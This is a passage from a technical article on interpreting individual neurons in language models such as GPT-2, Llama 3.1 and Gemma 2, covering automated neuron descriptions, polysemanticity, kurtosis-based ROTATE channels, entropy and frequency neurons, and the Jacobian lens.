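| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting improved the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Some improvement is expected because the rewriting step selects for this score. The version without rewriting also had several descriptions per neuron, so we can't tell from these gains whether several descriptions work better than one.

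The number of groups isn't a count of the neuron's features either, because the algorithm groups statements from GPT-4o's drafts rather than the texts themselves. A wordier draft can therefore produce more groups. One Llama neuron responds to the names Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Pullman and Orono, among others. The method of Choi and colleagues described it as responding to certain US cities, often in connection with a university. Liu and colleagues got three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and the names of any towns in the world. The third includes the other two, so these are not three unrelated features. "American college towns" would cover every name listed above.

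### What the strongest texts leave out

Suppose a neuron responds to many drinks but most strongly to coffee. The 20 strongest texts out of 50,000 might then all be about coffee, and the description would be "coffee". The test wouldn't reveal the mistake. The five strongest texts used in the test would also be about coffee, and if one text in 1,000 mentions tea, there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts does.

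Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, looked further down the range in the smallest GPT-2. Foote ran the model on 10,000 texts and collected up to 100 examples per neuron that reached at least 75% of the neuron's highest known activation. These were the first 100 rather than the strongest 100, to get more variety. To group them, Foote multiplied the vector $h$ that enters the neuron's layer by the neuron's input vector, entry by entry:

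$$e = h \odot w_{in}$$

The entries of $e$ add up to the dot product that determines the activation, so they show which parts of the input activated the neuron. In an invented example with three entries, the input vector is $(1, 1, 0)$, the text about coffee gives $h = (3, 0, 5)$, and the text about tea gives $h = (0, 3, 5)$. Both dot products are 3, so the activation is the same. The two $h$ vectors are similar, with a cosine of 0.74, but only because of the third entry, which the input vector multiplies by zero. The two $e$ vectors are $(3, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 3, 0)$, whose cosine is zero, so the method separates the two texts.

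Foote describes a neuron in layer 7 whose examples fall into six groups. Each group has its own meaning, but some are related, such as two that concern numbers of events. According to Foote, neurons with several related behaviors are quite common in GPT-2. One would expect this pattern from neurons that cover a semantic field, though a single example can't establish how common it is.

Another neuron had two behaviors, and examples of one outnumbered examples of the other by almost 50 to 1. A random sample of 20 examples would have about a two-in-three chance of including none of the rarer behavior, in which case the neuron would appear to have a single meaning.

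The method's examples don't show what the neuron does at ordinary strength, because an activation at 75% of the maximum is still high. The number of groups also depends on the threshold. Foote separated groups whose average cosine similarity fell below 0.5. A higher threshold would split some groups, and a lower one would merge some.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same product to divide the neuron itself. It groups the strongest examples in the same way, then distributes the neuron's input weights among several smaller units, one for each group. A weight that matters mainly for one group goes to that group's unit, and the units share the remaining weights equally. The units' outputs add up exactly to the original neuron's value before the activation function, so the model's behavior doesn't change. This avoids the reconstruction error of SAEs. But the researchers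 developed the method mainly on image models. It also still finds the groups from the strongest examples, so it can miss a behavior that appears only at lower activations.

### A different dataset can suggest a different meaning

Any description based on examples also depends on where the examples come from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined BERT, an older language model that reads a whole sentence at once. The study's "neurons" are entries of the final vector that represents a sentence, not hidden MLP units. An entry could seem to stand for one simple concept while encoding something much more complex.

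The study attributes the illusion partly to common text datasets, which contain only narrow slices of all possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. The illusion also appeared for combinations of several entries, so switching from neurons to other directions is not enough to avoid it.

For a neuron that covers drinks, a description based on recipes might be "milk and juice", while one based on restaurant reviews might be "wine and beer". Each would be partly right. To see a wider range of behavior, Choi and colleagues combined a million chat conversations with text from the web. This reduces the problem, but the top examples can still come from whichever part of the data activates the neuron most strongly.

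### Testing a description in both directions

The original method's score can miss large errors even when the description comes from good examples. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons that scored at least 0.8, which were among the best-described neurons in the model.

For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it, and the researchers checked whether they activated the neuron when used in a sentence. They also collected texts that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description. Only 64% of the words and phrases that fit the description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the texts that activated it fit the description. The original score did not predict which descriptions would do well, as its correlation with the combined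 result was −0.1.

One neuron had the description "days of the week". It was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Huang and colleagues explain the high original scores with an example. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but a test with five random texts will almost never include "2001". The coffee neuron's description is too narrow instead, and this error goes unnoticed for the same reason.

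Their own test counted any activation above zero as a response, so a very weak response to an unrelated word counted as much as a strong one. This strictness may have lowered the 50% figure, but it doesn't explain why some words that should have activated the neuron didn't do so at all.

The second part of the study tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that affect the model's answers. In a typical test, GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2023 is" with some neurons set to the activations they would have if the year were 2000. If these neurons represent the year, the answer should change to 2001. The tests also covered verb tenses, unit conversions, capitals, and number comparisons.

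On most tasks, neurons with a matching description had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Neurons with descriptions about numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons the researchers chose by comparing activations on relevant and irrelevant words. The difficulty of detecting a single neuron's weak contribution can't fully explain this result, because the researchers changed up to a whole layer of neurons at once and compared groups of equal size.

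They found no task on which changing one neuron changed the answer as expected. Miller and Neo's " an" neuron and Arora and colleagues' neuron for capitals had much clearer effects. Both groups had searched for neurons by their effect on the output, which seems to work better than searching for a phrase in descriptions of what activates them.

### One word with two meanings

A description can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is by listing two meanings of one word as if they were separate topics. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found that a shared word produces more overlap in neuron activity than a shared meaning does.

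The study, by Ait Hou and Hwa, compares pairs of sentences of four kinds:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" for money, twice | "bank" for money and "bank" of a river |
| Different words | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

They did this for 407 words with at least two clearly different meanings, in nine models. For each pair, they measured how similar the neurons' activations were on the two words. They then calculated how much more a shared word contributed than a shared meaning, relative to the full range:

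$$R = \frac{\text{same word only} - \text{same meaning only}}{\text{same word and meaning} - \text{neither}}$$

Any value above zero means the word mattered more. In GPT-2, $R$ fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, and it averaged 0.45 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Part of this effect may come from measuring the activations at the word itself. GPT-2 processes "bank" in "the bank of the river" before "river", so it may lack the context to tell which meaning applies. BERT uses the whole sentence, and its lowest value was 0.21. This is lower than GPT-2's but still above zero, so the order of processing can't be the only cause.

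When the researchers corrected a standard measure of polysemanticity for shared words, only about 10% of the GPT-2 neurons that had counted as polysemantic no longer did. They consider this a lower bound, and they don't deny that some neurons combine unrelated concepts. Shared word forms also can't explain why a neuron responds to both "coffee" and "tea".

### One abstract idea with many instances

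Different words can be instances of one idea. On this view, many neurons that people call polysemantic have a single meaning that is more abstract than the usual labels. For example, a neuron might respond to the closing remarks of sales emails, which can contain almost any words. What counts as one concept also depends on the observer's language. If a language had separate words for a gate for people and a gate for vehicles, its speakers might think a neuron for the English word "gate" mixed two concepts.

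The idea may also be unfamiliar to the observer. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical researcher who knows little about thermodynamics and examines a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's value rises when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it is polysemantic.

Some abstract idea can connect almost any two topics. If a neuron responds to erotic stories and cooking instructions, someone could say that it represents sensory pleasure. If so, the neuron should also respond to texts about massages, warm baths and perhaps music. If it does, "sensory pleasure" is a better description than a list of the two topics. If it responds only to the original two, the list predicts its behavior better.

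### What a description of a broad neuron should predict

The same requirement applies to a neuron that promotes a semantic field. Suppose a neuron contributes 0.8 to the logits of "coffee" and "tea", 0.4 to those of "juice" and "milk", and nothing to those of "wine", "beer", "soup", "cup", "time" and "paper". The explanation "this neuron promotes drinks" predicts the same positive contribution for all six drinks and none for the other four words.

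If we test this description only on "coffee", "tea", "time" and "paper", its correlation with the real contributions is 1. On all ten words, the correlation is only 0.61, because the description wrongly includes wine and beer and treats juice like coffee. A more exact description, "coffee and tea, juice and milk half as much, no alcohol", has a correlation of 1 on all ten words. Because the correlation depends on which words we test, a useful test includes less typical members of the group and words just outside it.

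Vague wording makes such a test impossible, because nobody can count errors at the edge of a group without knowing where the edge should be. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues quote the description "mentions of pizza and related food items" and point out that it could mean Italian food in general, the ingredients of pizza, or both.

The description should also include the size of the effect, which a correlation does not measure. If every contribution in the example were ten times larger, the correlation would stay the same. But a contribution of 0.8 multiplies the odds of "coffee" against "paper" by about 2.2, while a contribution of 8 multiplies them by about 3,000.

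Checking which words a neuron promotes is easier in one way than checking what activates it, because the dot products rank the whole vocabulary, while activations can be checked only on the texts someone has collected. One can therefore go down the entire ranking and see where the drinks end, at least for the neuron's direct effect. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which evaluates descriptions of what activates neurons in image models, leaves rigorous tests of descriptions of their effects to future work.

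## Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2: splitting one neuron's word list into groups

A neuron's dot products rank the whole vocabulary, so a program can search them for groups of words without running the model on any text. Avrahamy and colleagues wrote one, ROTATE, and applied it to neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. It splits a neuron's weight vector into 50 parts, each with its own list of words. One neuron may serve dozens of features, or ROTATE may be dividing a single broad feature into narrow pieces.

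ROTATE looks for parts with high vocabulary kurtosis, meaning that their effect is concentrated on a few words. A neuron that promotes many words a little has lower kurtosis than one that promotes a single word well above the others. But a neuron can lack a leading word for other reasons, and some of these neurons promote no topic.

### A measure of concentration

Let $z_t = w_{out} \cdot u_t$ be a neuron's dot product with token $t$. If $\mu$ is the mean of these values over all $V$ tokens and $s$ is their standard deviation, then

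$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V} \sum_t \left( \frac{z_t - \mu}{s} \right)^4$$

The fourth power gives outliers a very large weight. A token one standard deviation from the mean adds 1 to the sum, and a token seven standard deviations away adds 2,401. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. (Avrahamy and colleagues subtract 3, so on their scale it has a kurtosis of 0.)

In an invented example, the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, and a neuron has a dot product of 1 with twenty of them and 0 with the rest. The mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.14. Each of the twenty tokens is seven standard deviations above the mean, and the others are very close to the mean. The kurtosis is $20 \times 7^4 / 1{,}000$, or about 48.

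| Tokens with a dot product of 1 (out of 1,000) | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 998 |
| 20 | 48 |
| 60 | 14.7 |
| 200 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 1 |

The kurtosis is 48 whether the twenty words are all drinks or have nothing in common, because the formula doesn't use the words' meanings. It is also 48 if the twenty dot products are 0.1 instead of 1, since the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. So kurtosis doesn't measure how strongly a neuron promotes its words.

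Real neurons have nonzero dot products with all tokens, which makes a weakly promoted group hard to detect. Suppose a neuron's dot products with 1,000 words follow a normal distribution, except that twenty of them are raised by a fixed amount. If that amount is ten standard deviations of the normal distribution, the kurtosis is about 23. At three standard deviations it is 4.0, and at one it is 3.02. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, so this measure barely distinguishes the last neuron from a random vector, even though the neuron promotes a group.

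A kurtosis near 3 can mean that a neuron promotes a very large group, promotes a small group weakly, or mixes many groups, or that its dot products are noise.

### Suppression, partition and switching off attention

Gurnee and colleagues sorted the neurons of GPT-2 Medium by their effect on the vocabulary, using the variance, skewness and kurtosis of the dot products. Skewness uses a third power where kurtosis uses a fourth, and it is positive when the outliers are above the mean. Prediction neurons, such as the one for years, have high kurtosis and positive skewness, while suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skewness.

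A suppression neuron may have a topic, but the top of its word list won't show it because the affected words are at the bottom. Its activations can be misleading too. Gurnee and colleagues observed that a neuron that makes years less likely is active much more often when the next token is a year. They suggest that such neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the neuron could correctly label it "years" but wrongly conclude that it promotes them.

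Partition neurons divide the vocabulary into two large groups, promoting one and suppressing the other. One such neuron promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that don't. In GPT-2, the space usually marks the start of a new word, so this neuron helps determine whether the current word continues. Its function is simple, but its top 30 tokens could look like a random assortment of words. Partition neurons stand out for their high variance. Their kurtosis can be very low. If a neuron promotes half the vocabulary and suppresses the other half by the same amount, its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value.

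Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle layer onward, until suppression neurons abruptly outnumber them at the very end of the network. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all five of their GPT-2 Medium models, and largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

In a search for neurons that are active on the same texts in all five models, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one model met the criterion for a close match in the others. Almost all of the matched neurons in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. These three types therefore describe this small minority well, but may not fit the typical neuron.

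Some neurons mainly affect a later attention head, so their word lists may be of little use. When a head attends only to the first token of a text, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream, effectively switching it off. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that makes a head in layer 5 attend more to the first token. To confirm this, they removed the neuron's output from that head's input. The head then attended less to the first token, and its output grew.

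### Neurons that adjust confidence

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium puzzled Gurnee and colleagues. It had the 15th largest weights in the model, but its dot products varied less across the vocabulary than any other neuron's. Raising all logits equally doesn't change the probabilities, so the neuron seemed to do almost nothing, yet large weights are unlikely to persist without a use because training penalizes them.

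The neuron turned out to work through normalization, which most calculations of a neuron's contribution treat as a constant. Suppose the final residual stream has length 10 and would give three words logits of 4, 2 and 0. A neuron then adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to the residual stream and to all unembedding vectors. The total length becomes 20, so after normalization the original part is half as large as before, and the logits become 2, 1 and 0. The words keep their order, but the probability of the first falls from 87% to 67% and that of the third rises from 2% to 9%.

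Gurnee and colleagues called this an entropy neuron because entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads probability over possible words. They also found a neuron in the previous layer that writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes the model more confident.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how entropy neurons work in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. In the smallest GPT-2, about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on any logit, and six entropy neurons in the last layer write almost entirely along these directions. The researchers set each neuron to its average activation twice, once letting the normalization change and once holding it constant. Holding it constant made the effect on the loss much smaller for the entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons. They found similar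 neurons in other models, including Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

Entropy neurons seem to protect the model from confident mistakes. In one text with the misspelling "Mesotheraphy", GPT-2 confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes". An active entropy neuron made the prediction less confident, which reduced the loss. Overall, entropy neurons affect the loss much less than they affect the entropy. Baroni and colleagues confirmed this in GPT-2 Medium by switching off its three strongest entropy neurons.

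Large weights are not a reliable sign of an entropy neuron. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selects the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights, then picks the ten whose effects on the logits have the lowest variance. But Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Copying Modulation* that the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller output vectors than other neurons, so this selection could miss them. Tighidet and colleagues instead look for neurons whose effects on the logits have low variance and whose output vectors lie mostly along directions that have little effect on the logits.

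Stolfo and colleagues also found token-frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. If such a neuron adds 0.2 for each unit of the natural logarithm, a word 100 times as common as another gains 0.92 relative to it, which multiplies its odds against the rarer word by 2.5. If the neuron promotes rarer tokens instead, its top tokens are rare ones that may have nothing else in common.

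One neuron in Pythia 410M favors rare tokens, and this brings the model's predictions closer to overall token frequencies because the model would otherwise predict common tokens more often than they occur. To identify such neurons, the researchers set a neuron to its average activation, then undid only the part of the resulting logit change that follows token frequency. If this substantially shrinks the effect on the loss, the neuron works at least partly through frequency.

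| Type of neuron | Its dot products | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes a semantic field | Related words stand out at the top | Compare the promoted words with words just outside the field |
| Suppresses a semantic field | Related words stand out at the bottom | Read the end of the ranking as well as the top |
| Partitions the vocabulary | Large effects on most tokens | Look for a shared form, such as a space at the start |
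| Adjusts confidence through normalization | Nearly the same for all tokens | Hold normalization constant and see whether the effect shrinks |
| Follows token frequency | Rise or fall with the logarithm of frequency | Undo the change that follows frequency and see whether the effect shrinks |

In gated models like Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, the first two types are harder to tell apart because a negative activation turns promotion into suppression. The sign of the skewness is meaningful only together with the sign of the activation.

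### How ROTATE works

Avrahamy and colleagues suspected that a neuron with low kurtosis may be a sum of several directions with high kurtosis. In the 1,000-token example, a neuron that promotes twenty drinks, twenty tools and twenty months has a kurtosis of 14.7, while each group alone has a kurtosis of 48. Searching for directions with high kurtosis could therefore recover the groups from the neuron.

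For a weight vector $w$, ROTATE looks for a vector $v$ of the same length that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

Here $z$ contains the dot products of $v$ with all token vectors, and $\text{Kurt}$ is the kurtosis minus 3. The first term rewards vectors that act on few tokens. The second penalizes vectors that point away from $w$, since otherwise the search could return a concentrated direction unrelated to the neuron. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting $v$ a vocabulary channel.

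To get from $w$ to $v$, the program multiplies $w$ by a reflection matrix:

$$R = I - 2\,\frac{h h^T}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

This turns $w$ into its mirror image across the plane perpendicular to $h$. For example, if $w = (3, 4)$ and $h = (-2, 4)$, the mirror image is $(5, 0)$, which also has length 5. The program adjusts only $h$, which has as many entries as $w$, far fewer than a general rotation matrix has. A true rotation requires two reflections, but one gave virtually the same results.

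The search runs as follows:

1. Start with a random $h$ and adjust it until the loss stops improving, for at most 3,000 steps.
2. Save $v$ as a channel and find the tokens whose dot products with it are several standard deviations from the mean.
3. Mask these tokens by setting their dot products to zero in all later rounds.
4. Start again with a new random $h$, for 50 rounds in total.

The program also masks "glitch tokens" from the start. These tokens rarely appeared in the model's training, and their extreme vectors would otherwise dominate the kurtosis.

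Masking is necessary because the search otherwise keeps finding the same channel. When the researchers ran it 20 times per neuron without masking, the top tokens of the runs overlapped heavily. The channels could rebuild only a small part of the original vector, scoring 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 with masking.

Avrahamy and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at 50 rather than estimating how many features each neuron has. They chose 50 because the channels together then approximate the original vector well, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The similarity is high partly because the loss pulls every channel toward $w$.

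### Do coherent neurons have a high kurtosis?

ROTATE assumes that high kurtosis is a sign of a single concept. To check this, Avrahamy and colleagues compared "concept vectors" in Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B with randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. The concept vectors are neuron output vectors that *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had linked to specific concepts. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama 2 and 95% in OLMo.

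The comparison is partly circular, because Hong and colleagues found their concept vectors by looking at the words the vectors promote. This made neurons with a few conspicuous words more likely to be included. The vectors do matter to the models, since removing them also removes the associated knowledge. But the comparison shows only that neurons with a recognizable concept tend to have a high kurtosis, whereas ROTATE depends on the reverse, that a vector with a high kurtosis has a single concept.

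High kurtosis comes from training, not from the random starting weights. In OLMo 2 7B, median kurtosis was near that of a normal distribution before training and rose sharply early on, mostly in the middle and final layers. But kurtosis would also rise if training produced neurons that each promote several unrelated words, so this doesn't establish what high kurtosis means.

### Testing the channels

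Most of the tests concern the gate vector, which largely determines when a neuron is active, so they examine the contexts a neuron responds to rather than the words it promotes. Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers per model. A language model wrote a short description of each channel based on its top 50 tokens and best-matching texts.

The researchers measured faithfulness by having a language model write 40 sentences that fit a channel's description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the first set. To measure completeness, they took texts that strongly activated the neuron and found the channel that best matched each text. Another model then had to pick that channel's description from five options. The other four came from different neurons, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

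The researchers ran the same tests on features from sparse autoencoders, using two ways of describing the features.

| | Faithfulness: ROTATE | Faithfulness: SAE | Faithfulness: random | Completeness: ROTATE | Completeness: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.40–0.44 |
| Llama 3.1, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.40–0.41 |
| Gemma 2, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.36–0.42 |
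| Gemma 2, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.35–0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.42–0.49 |

ROTATE did better everywhere, but the comparison favors it somewhat. The SAEs had learned to describe the residual stream, not to split neurons, and each neuron received only the 15 closest SAE features, compared with 50 ROTATE channels. In the other layers tested, ROTATE's completeness was lower, between 0.36 and 0.44.

In Gemma, more than half of the channels failed the faithfulness test. If every channel with a correct description passes and the others pass at the random rate, then about 61% of the descriptions are correct in layer 18 of Llama and 30% in layer 18 of Gemma, or roughly 31 and 15 channels out of 50. These rough estimates may be too low, because a real but weak channel could fail a test with 40 sentences, but they are a reason not to count all 50 channels as features.

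The researchers also removed single channels from the gate vector. Removing a channel brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts that matched that channel and left it nearly unchanged on texts that matched others. Some drop on the matching texts was expected, because the researchers had assigned each text to the channel with which it had the largest dot product, but this didn't guarantee that the other texts would be largely unaffected.

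For output vectors, they had to test the channels differently, because an active neuron adds all of them at once. They used a prompt that makes the model repeat what it is given, and inserted a scaled copy of the output vector into the model in place of one of the prompt's tokens. They let the model generate text and measured the share of generated tokens that were among the channel's top 50. Removing the channel from the vector reduced this share by 87 to 90%. Removing a different channel increased it by 14 to 24% on average.

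In one Gemma neuron, for example, a channel for "wasn't", "didn't" and similar words accounted for about 18% of the generated tokens, and removing it reduced this to about 2%. The effects of removing other channels varied widely around their average, however, with a standard deviation of 55 to 60 percentage points, so many channels must have gained or lost a lot when the researchers removed another one. The test also shows how the model processes the vector when the vector replaces a word at the start of the network, which may differ from what the neuron does in its usual place.

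### A contest between descriptions

Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channel descriptions into descriptions of whole neurons, one for positive and one for negative activations. They compared these with the descriptions by Choi and colleagues, and with new ones based on each neuron's word lists and the texts that activated it most strongly. A language model was given a text that activated the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. It compared each pair in both orders, and a description won only if it was chosen both times.

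The ROTATE descriptions won two to three times as often as their competitors. They did especially well on moderately strong activations ranked 100th to 500th, where they won 63 to 69% of the comparisons with the descriptions by Choi and colleagues. On the texts that activated the neuron most strongly, they nearly tied with the descriptions based on those texts and the word lists. This fits the earlier point that the strongest texts can leave out much of what a neuron responds to.

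But the instructions to the judge favored descriptions with many themes. The judge was supposed to choose a description if at least one of its themes fit the text, and not penalize it for the others. One winning description for a Llama neuron listed the word "the" along with workplace interactions, code, philosophical concepts, logins, geography and possibly female names. The text was about a cruise ship's dining room, and the neuron was active on the word "the". The losing description was "proper nouns; context indicating inquiry or explanation".

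The judge compared descriptions only on texts that activated the neuron, so it would not penalize a description for also covering many texts that do not activate it. Huang and colleagues' test in both directions would penalize such a description, as would the faithfulness test, but Avrahamy and colleagues used the faithfulness test only for single channels. The comparison therefore shows that the combined descriptions cover more of a neuron's behavior, but not that they are more precise.

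### Many features or one field cut finely?

The published examples include neurons of both kinds. For one Llama neuron, three channels of the output vector have these top words:

- "follow"
- "order" and "orders"
- "submission", "submit" and "obedience"

All three could belong to a single feature, roughly "doing what one is told". A Gemma neuron's channels concern riding, parents and mechanics, which are much harder to group under one feature. Avrahamy and colleagues selected these examples, so we can't tell from them which kind of neuron is more common.

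The kurtosis term can't distinguish a neuron that promotes sixty drinks from the one that promotes drinks, tools and months, because both have a kurtosis of 14.7. Splitting the sixty drinks into three groups of twenty also raises the kurtosis to 48. The score would improve further if each group contained only the forms of one word. Many published channels look like this, for example "ride", "Ride", "riding", "rides" and "ridden", or "school" and "School".

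Masking adds to the problem. If the first round finds "coffee" and its variants in a neuron for drinks, the program masks them, so the next round has to find something else. It might return "tea" and later "juice", although all three belong to the same feature. Related words have similar vectors, which makes very narrow groups less likely because a direction that promotes "coffee" also promotes "tea" to some extent. But the forms of one word are usually even more similar to each other, so they are easy to separate from the rest of the feature.

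Avrahamy and colleagues ran ROTATE four times on 50 Gemma neurons, with different starting values each time. After they matched the channels between runs, the average cosine similarity was 0.9, and the top tokens overlapped by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that the channels reflect the weights and not the starting values. However, a program that always divided a group of related words in the same way would be just as stable, since the token vectors don't change between runs.

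ROTATE does more than split the neuron's ordinary word list into groups. The researchers tried splitting the list directly, with the top 50 tokens as one group, the next 50 as another, and so on. Only 10% of these groups passed the faithfulness test, and completeness was 4%, well below chance. In a sample of 20 Gemma gate vectors, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the neuron's own top 200. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the middle of the vocabulary.

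Avrahamy and colleagues take this to mean that ROTATE finds words the usual list leaves out. It also means that the full vector isn't especially aligned with many of these words. One channel may align with a word while the others cancel this out, or the word may be filler in a top 50 where only a few tokens stand out. On the input side, a canceled word can still be informative, because a text may match one channel and not the others. On the output side, the neuron always adds the full vector, so if the contributions to a word cancel, the neuron doesn't directly change that word's logit relative to a typical word's. The researchers measured the ranks only for gate vectors, so we don't know how often this happens for output vectors.

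The other tests don't separate the two explanations either. In the completeness test, the wrong answers came from other neurons, so a text about obeying orders would fit "follow", "orders" and "submission" better than it fits "horse riding", whether or not the three are separate features. Removing channels has the same limitation. In a neuron for drinks, removing a "coffee" channel should silence the neuron on texts about coffee but not on texts about tea. That would show that the weights for the two words are separable, but they would also be separable if the neuron had a single broad feature.

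A better test would apply ROTATE to vectors with known contents, some built from words in one field and others from words in several unrelated fields. If both kinds produced about the same number of channels, that number would not be evidence of polysemanticity. One could also measure whether channels from the same neuron are more similar in meaning than channels from different neurons. Three channels about obedience would then be weaker evidence of polysemanticity than one each about riding, parents and mechanics.

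Even these tests would cover only features that correspond to words. Avrahamy and colleagues point out that ROTATE isn't designed to find functions such as adjusting confidence or tracking a token's position in the text. It therefore makes sense to check whether a neuron without a leading word is one of the types in the earlier table before interpreting its channels.

Dividing a neuron's output into channels makes no difference to its direct effect on the next word. When the Llama neuron is active, it can't promote "follow" without also adding its contributions to "orders" and "submission". The division matters only if a later part of the model responds to one channel and not the others.

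## The “John” neuron in Llama 3.1: many triggers, one contribution

An active neuron adds the same output vector, or its reverse, whatever text activates it. For example, Shone and Dunlap found that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel.

This neuron looks polysemantic if we judge it by its triggers, because computer security and the New Testament have little to do with each other. Choi and colleagues' automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John. But the neuron makes the same contribution in both texts, and it promotes the right word each time.

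The obvious label is "the next word is John". If that is correct, the neuron should also be active just before "John" in "John Lennon" or "John Keats". Two prompts can't show how many Johns it covers. The neuron can't produce either fact by itself, since its output vector is the same for both. Other parts of the model have to recognize the program or the Gospel and activate the neuron.

### A negative activation that promotes a word

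A gated neuron's activation is the product of a gate value and a second factor, which can be negative. Shone and Dunlap report that the "John" neuron's activation is always negative when its gate is open. The neuron therefore subtracts its output vector $w$, or equivalently adds $-w$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gate value is 3 and the second factor is −1, so the activation is −3. If the dot product of $w$ with the unembedding vector of "John" is −0.8, the contribution is

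$$c_{\text{John}} = (-3) \times (-0.8) = 2.4$$

This multiplies the odds of "John" by about 11 relative to any word the neuron doesn't affect. A word with a dot product of +0.8 receives −2.4, so its odds fall by the same factor.

"John" is therefore near the bottom of the neuron's word list, and the neuron suppresses the words at the top whenever its gate is open. One has to check the sign of the large activations before interpreting such a list. Small activations can still have the opposite sign, as with the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B.

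### What the remaining layers do to a vector

The logit lens treats an internal vector as if the remaining layers had no effect on it. Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with a newer method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which estimates the average effect of those layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the J-lens.

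To build the lens for layer $\ell$, they ran the model on 1,000 prompts that resemble its training text. At each position $t$, they calculated how a tiny change to the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ would change the final residual stream, both at that position and at every later position $t'$. The result is a matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian. The lens is the average of these matrices:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

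Apart from normalization, the score of token $t$ for a neuron is $u_t \cdot (J_\ell\, w_{out})$. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

In an invented model whose vectors have only two entries, "cup" has the unembedding vector $(1, 0)$ and "coffee" has $(0, 1)$. A neuron in a middle layer writes $(1, 0)$, so the logit lens gives "cup" a score of 1 and "coffee" a score of 0. If the later layers, on average, halve the first entry and add 0.8 times its original value to the second, the vector becomes $(0.5, 0.8)$, and "coffee" has the higher score.

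The two lenses also differ because the J-lens includes effects on later positions. When a model reads the name "Michael Jordan", a neuron may add information about basketball that the model uses only several words later. The J-lens captures this effect even if "basketball" is very unlikely as the next word.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens on six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found these hidden words more reliably on all six, though its advantage was modest on two. On one prompt, it listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but it returned meaningless fragments in about the first 58% of the model's layers.

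The two lenses mostly agreed in the last several layers, so the choice between them should matter little for the "John" neuron, which is near the end of Llama's 32 layers. The choice matters more for neurons in the middle layers.

### Limits of the J-lens

The J-lens can only name concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". The lens's lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and some lists in later layers make no sense to a human reader.

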